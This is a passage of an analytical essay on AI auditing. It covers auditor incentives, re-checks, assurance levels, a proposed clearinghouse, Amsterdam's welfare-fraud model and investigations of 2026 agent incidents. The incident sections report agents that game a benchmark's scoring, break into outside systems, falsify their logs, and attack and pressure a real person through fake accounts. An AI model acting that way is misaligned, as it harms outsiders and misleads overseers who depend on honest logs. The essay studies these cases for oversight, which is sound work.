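AI auditors have the same conflict of interest, because they also depend on their clients for work. Raji and colleagues point to AI audits in which the audited company chose the auditor, paid for the work or controlled what the public saw of it. Assigning auditors to companies and paying them from a pool would remove the first two problems, whatever the auditor measures, and requiring every report to be published would deal with the third.

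Re-checks are also efficient. If an auditor files ten false reports a year and a regulator accurately re-checks a random fifth of all reports, the chance of catching at least one false report is:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

Re-checking an audit works only if two honest examiners would get about the same answer. Pollution has an agreed unit, a legal limit and a known method of measurement. The hiring tool's selection rates are almost as well defined. A second auditor with the same records and the same definition of "advance" would also find rates of 22% and 18%, so it would be hard to excuse different figures in the first report. A regulator could apply the Gujarat method to New York's bias audits almost unchanged.

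A duty like reducing risks to public debate has no such number, so two careful auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same platform. If a regulator fined auditors whenever a re-check disagreed with them, auditors would learn to predict the re-checker's opinion instead of forming their own. The same applies to an assistant's "helpfulness" or an agent's "good judgement" until someone defines a test.

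The system must also be the same at both visits. A technician who returned to a chimney a few weeks later could expect roughly similar smoke, but an AI provider can replace a model overnight. The first auditor therefore has to record the exact configuration, and the provider has to keep a copy. Otherwise the provider can blame any difference in the results on an update.

Random assignment also needs a reasonable number of auditors. Three firms did 17 of the first 19 European platform audits, and large firms like these often sell other services to the companies they might audit. After excluding firms with a conflict of interest, a regulator might have only one or two left to draw from.

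Gujarat's regulator could also punish plants, up to closing them, but New York City's law has no penalty for a bad impact ratio. Better incentives for auditors would improve New York's audit reports, but the Gujarat trial gives little reason to expect fairer tools without such a penalty.

### Grading the evidence

A certificate looks the same whether the examiner spent three days or three months. Brundage and colleagues designed their four assurance levels to show the difference. They recommend level 1 as the starting point for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. A level 2 auditor would see more confidential information, rely less on the company's own statements, and examine the whole organisation instead of one system. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

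The level describes the strength of the evidence, not the quality of the system. A company could do badly in a level 2 audit while another with the same faults does well in a level 1 audit that missed them. If the levels become widely used, some companies will surely advertise the number as if it were a quality score.

Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire when their assumptions fail, not on a fixed date. They warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. An auditor would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse automatically if, for example, the company changed the model. Slow-moving matters such as management would be reviewed periodically, major releases and serious incidents would trigger new reviews, and software would monitor the fastest-changing settings. An employer would learn much more about the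 hiring tool this way than from a four-year certificate, including that the four-point finding applied to a cut-off of 60 and had lapsed when the provider changed the cut-off.

One proposal for protecting independence would have auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. These measures would make biased audits less likely, but the company could still choose and pay its auditor.

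### A clearinghouse for auditors

Garcia and Siegel Singh's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) goes further on payment. It proposes that the US government create a clearinghouse to accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from AI companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. This would apply two of Gujarat's changes to AI audits, since companies would no longer choose their auditors or pay them directly. The clearinghouse would also need random re-checks, because auditors whose work nobody checks can save effort by passing everyone.

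Most commercial AI audits rely on companies' own tests or on testers that the companies select, but government laboratories such as NIST test face recognition themselves. Garcia and Siegel Singh therefore overstate the point when they say that all AI safety claims rest on company-run or company-selected testing. Their comparison with toys and company accounts, which they cite as examples of proper outside scrutiny, is also of limited help because toy makers and public companies generally pay their own examiners. Those industries rely on accreditation, detailed standards and oversight of the auditors, and Gujarat's trial suggests that these safeguards may not be enough.

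The opt-in fee is the weakest part of the plan. A developer that expects a bad result can stay out, just as an employer in New York can decide that its hiring tool falls outside the law. Even with honest auditors, the clearinghouse would then have a sample of companies that makes the industry look better than it is. Congress could make membership compulsory, or government departments could refuse to buy from companies that stay out. The second option is probably easier to adopt, but it wouldn't affect companies that don't sell to the government.

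### Cost, capture and unfinished standards

Brundage and colleagues accept that the cost of an audit rises with the level of assurance and that automation will remove only part of that cost. Many tests in Singapore's 2025 pilot took 50 to 100 hours, while a level 1 audit takes weeks or months. If every provider of a hiring tool had to pay for work on that scale after each release, small providers would leave the market or release fewer improvements. A common fund could charge companies by size, but large companies would probably object to paying for their competitors' audits.

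The extra cost of a deep audit is easiest to justify where errors do serious harm and outsiders can't see them. The case is stronger for a tool that rejects job applicants without their knowledge than for a shop's chatbot that misquotes opening hours, which doesn't need a deep audit. The EU currently plans to let the hiring tool's provider do the assessment.

Any intermediary between companies and auditors is at risk of capture. A clearinghouse would depend on industry fees, and its staff would come from a small field in which people often move between developers, auditors and government. Its directors might hesitate to assign a strict auditor to the company that pays the largest fee. Random assignment would limit this problem, but someone would still have to decide which auditors are eligible.

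A president who could pressure a federal agency could also pressure the clearinghouse. Garcia and Siegel Singh worry that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies and exposed them to partisan influence, though they still want direct government oversight of auditing firms. Publishing the results of the draw and of the re-checks would make interference easier to spot but wouldn't prevent it.

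The lack of mature standards is the hardest objection to answer, because even honest, well-paid auditors can't apply a criterion that nobody has written. Europe postponed its rules largely for this reason. Brundage and colleagues fear that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise. Raji and colleagues found that nearly all the audit schemes they surveyed in other fields had specific standards. If a clearinghouse randomly assigned auditors who each had their own idea of fairness, a company's result would depend partly on which auditor it got.

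But waiting for complete standards would delay useful work. A regulator could start with properties that two auditors can already measure in the same way, such as the selection rates of a hiring tool or the error rate of a face search at a stated threshold. It could assign auditors to these audits at random, pay them from a pool and re-check a fifth of their reports. A trial could do this for half of the employers in one city and let the rest choose and pay their own auditors. Within a couple of years, it would show how inaccurate the published figures had been.

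## Case investigations by outside inquiries and public auditors

A regulator can learn how many of its auditors' reports are false by re-checking a fifth of them, but learning why a particular system went wrong requires studying that case closely. Journalists did this with a welfare model in Amsterdam, and researchers did it twice in 2026 with AI agents that had attacked outsiders during tests.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

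Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation, in 2019. Caseworkers did this by hand, and more than half of the resulting investigations found nothing wrong. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model scored applicants on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and the number of addresses on file, but not on gender, nationality or age.

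Amsterdam measured fairness by the false positive share, the proportion of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flags. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, compares this measure with three others for the original model in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
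| False positive share: wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate: wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate: wrongly flagged, out of everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the first three measures the model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants, and by the last it was harsher on Dutch ones. The measures are connected:

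false positive share = share flagged × false discovery rate

If the model flags 35% of Dutch and 53% of non-Dutch applicants, and the city equalises the false positive share at 15% of all applicants in each group, then 43% of the flags on Dutch applicants must be wrong, against 28% of those on non-Dutch applicants. When the groups' true rates differ, no model that wrongly flags anyone can equalise all four measures. Lighthouse Reports calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed in that case, which slightly overstates the problem, because a poor model can improve on several measures at once.

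The city tested the original model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff re-investigated the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

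The developers then reweighted the training data so that non-Western applicants' past cases counted for less if they had deserved investigation and for more if they had not. Afterwards, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal. The city reported in the Dutch Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

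In the summer of 2023 the city ran the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model also flagged more people than intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. That November the city official in charge of social affairs stopped the pilot. The city estimates it had spent about €535,000 on it.

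The test and the pilot can both be right because they measured different applicants. The same model can show a gap with one group of applicants and none with another, as with the hiring tool at two employers. A modest change in the applicants would be enough to create a gap. Suppose the model wrongly flags 30% of applicants with several addresses on file and 5% of the rest, and 40% of both men and women have several addresses. If that share rose to 53% among women only, they would be 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Amsterdam's training data did differ from real life. More than half of the past cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population.

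The city reweighted by nationality but did nothing about gender, so the correction's success before the pilot was not evidence that men and women would fare equally.

Chance may also have contributed. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, the 95% confidence interval around the 22% difference would run from 2% less likely to 52% more likely. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off score was too low for live applicants. That would explain the excess flags but not why the bias changed direction, which nobody has established.

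European data protection law barred the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists wrote tests, and the city ran them on the real data and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this as the first such arrangement that the journalists know of. They had to place some trust in the city, which could have invented the numbers, though the numbers matched its internal reports. The city also couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results.

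Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, had warned that a model balanced by nationality could still discriminate against migrant women. The totals could not be used to check this because they covered one characteristic at a time.

The published accounts disagree about whether people still screened applications during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. According to Pulitzer Center, a person also reviewed each application. Only the second design could have let the city compare how the model and the caseworkers treated the same applicants.

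The caseworkers were biased too. Before the pilot, the city found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that did badly in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that by stopping Smart Check, the city chose to go back to the caseworkers' process. The city has promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times.

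A council of benefit recipients and advocates had opposed the project on other grounds. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so an algorithm that scored everyone was disproportionate. A bias test cannot resolve that objection, which would apply equally to a model with no gap between groups. The city did get an answer to its own question from the pilot, whereas an auditor who had stopped at the test of the reweighted model would have passed the model on nationality.

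### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days on its premises. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation and its findings.

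The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid what they did. The agreement excluded how effective OpenAI's safeguards were and how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR has said that a full investigation should cover training and could take weeks or months.

The researchers couldn't query the main model, an unreleased one that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident. The researchers therefore had to rely on records and couldn't test how the model would have behaved in other circumstances.

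OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. It also depends on companies for access. METR acknowledges that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Paying auditors from a common pool would not remove this pressure as long as the company decides which auditors get access.

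OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Almost every agent in such a sample will look like an attacker. After the researchers pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used a shared message board, whether or not those agents had joined the attack. The researchers traced 100 random messages back to the agents that wrote them and estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

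They established much about how the agents coordinated. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found the message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. One agent acted as an organiser and, while active, sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the others.

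The agents' main motive was to cheat on the ExploitGym benchmark. Its makers estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be exploited in the required way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to fool the scoring software. They attacked Hugging Face mostly to find clues about how that software worked, not to steal answers. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. The agents had already worked out how to produce answers that would have scored as correct, but they believed that a second check, which OpenAI wasn't actually running, would examine how they had got them.

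Evidence about the agents' motives comes largely from their written reasoning, which may be incomplete. In this case their behaviour fits that reasoning well, since agents that only wanted the answers had no reason to continue once they had them.

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained falsified records, in which an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. The examples the researchers found were small tests and easy to spot, but the researchers couldn't rule out better forgeries. Auditors who rely on an agent's logs may therefore have to ask whether the agent could have altered them, even if the deployer is honest.

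The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran the other 5% of the agents. The copies overlooked data, invented differences between datasets and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR found no case in which they lied but isn't confident that it would have noticed. These problems probably affect message counts and timelines less than judgements about how deceptive an agent was.

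### Replaying an incident at the AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) could query the model it was investigating. In July 2026 it had been testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in an exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model had taken actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

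In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real person's software project and created fake accounts to pressure that person to accept it. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

The model had referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. That suggests it attacked because it mistook a real person for a fictional one, which would be a fairly innocent explanation. The transcript can't confirm this, since a model determined to finish its task might write the same words as an excuse. But if the mistake caused the attack, correcting it should prevent the attack.

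*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by rerunning part of the task. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the model's history with a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the code and added a fact, for example that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator in place of the internet. Because the rest of the summary stayed the same, they could attribute a consistent change in behaviour to the added fact. In separate runs, they asked the model directly whether an attack would harm a real person.

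The researchers repeated this with up to 16 added facts. With about four facts added, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. Even with all 16, it kept attacking in every run. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The instruction worked in the other 22 runs, so the model was evidently reading the summary and able to act on it. Facts about the victim changed its statements but not its actions, which is hard to explain as an honest mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues instead favour motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though human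 programmers use such assistants too. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas ordinary errors would probably have included some that supported the opposite conclusion.

The method's main weakness is that the replay was a simulation. If the model suspected this, its decision to continue is weaker evidence of how it would treat a real person. The researchers excluded GPT-6 Astra from the replay for this reason, and they believe the problem didn't significantly affect their findings on Mythos 5. They based this judgment partly on Mythos 5's written reasoning, which they can't independently verify.

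Six of the seven models in the replay, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. This result depends somewhat on the question, because when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch between what the models said and what they did in just three models, all from Anthropic.

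Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios to test whether the behaviour was peculiar to one incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in at most 8%. The figure for Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.1, was 0.3%. But Anthropic's newer models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement was real.

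The Institute was investigating an incident in its own testing, and it had chosen to connect the exercise to the internet. Its alignment report leaves security failings to separate work. It is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review. The Institute lacked information about how Anthropic had trained the model, so, like the team at OpenAI, it couldn't trace the behaviour to its source.

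### Why cases don't give failure rates

Investigators examined the OpenAI and Mythos 5 incidents because something had gone wrong, so these cases can't show how often agents attack outsiders in general. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents but withheld some details of the numbers. The 700 attackers would be 3.5% of 20,000 agents or 0.8% of 90,000. Even an exact percentage would apply only to one benchmark with many impossible tasks.

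The Institute's results include the total number of runs, so they give a rate of nine in 43, or 21%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 35%. That rate comes from a hacking exercise with the safeguards off, so a company that uses the model to write reports can't apply it to its own work.

The number of known cases also depends on how thoroughly someone searches. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covers separate incidents, describes a first search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three break-ins. That search had missed a set of transcripts of sessions with internet access, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Four in 481 million is not a failure rate either, because the larger search included a great many transcripts from other kinds of work.

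Access also skews the selection, since the best-documented cases tend to involve organisations that cooperate. Amsterdam immediately gave its documents to Lighthouse Reports, whose reporters had fought for more than a year to get similar material elsewhere. Rotterdam told the reporters it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam, the city the public can study in most detail, is therefore probably more careful than most.

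### Public auditors

Public auditors can choose their subjects without waiting for an accident or an invitation. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has so far concentrated on how agencies manage AI. An early GAO review found that 20 of 23 agencies reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, and that there was no government-wide guidance on acquiring and using it. GAO made 35 recommendations on this and related problems.

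GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) draws on interviews with officials who buy AI. Some had trouble getting technical experts, such as data scientists, to evaluate contractors' proposals, and officials found the costs hard to understand. Their agencies didn't regularly collect and share what they had learned.

These findings concern governance. The same review notes that agencies use AI to analyse veterans' benefit claims, but a veteran can't use a finding about shared lessons to learn how often the software misreads a claim. The findings are still useful, because an agency can't test its AI systems if it has no list of them, and one without technical staff may buy a poor product without noticing.

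A public auditor can also repeat the work it is checking, as New York's Comptroller did with the city's reviews of bias audits. GAO could apply this approach to AI systems by drawing 60 at random from the federal inventory and asking the agencies for each system's measured error rate and supporting records. If 12 of the 60 had no measured error rate, GAO could estimate that about 20% of all listed systems lacked one, give or take ten percentage points. To recalculate the error rates it received, GAO would need data scientists, whom some agencies already struggle to find.
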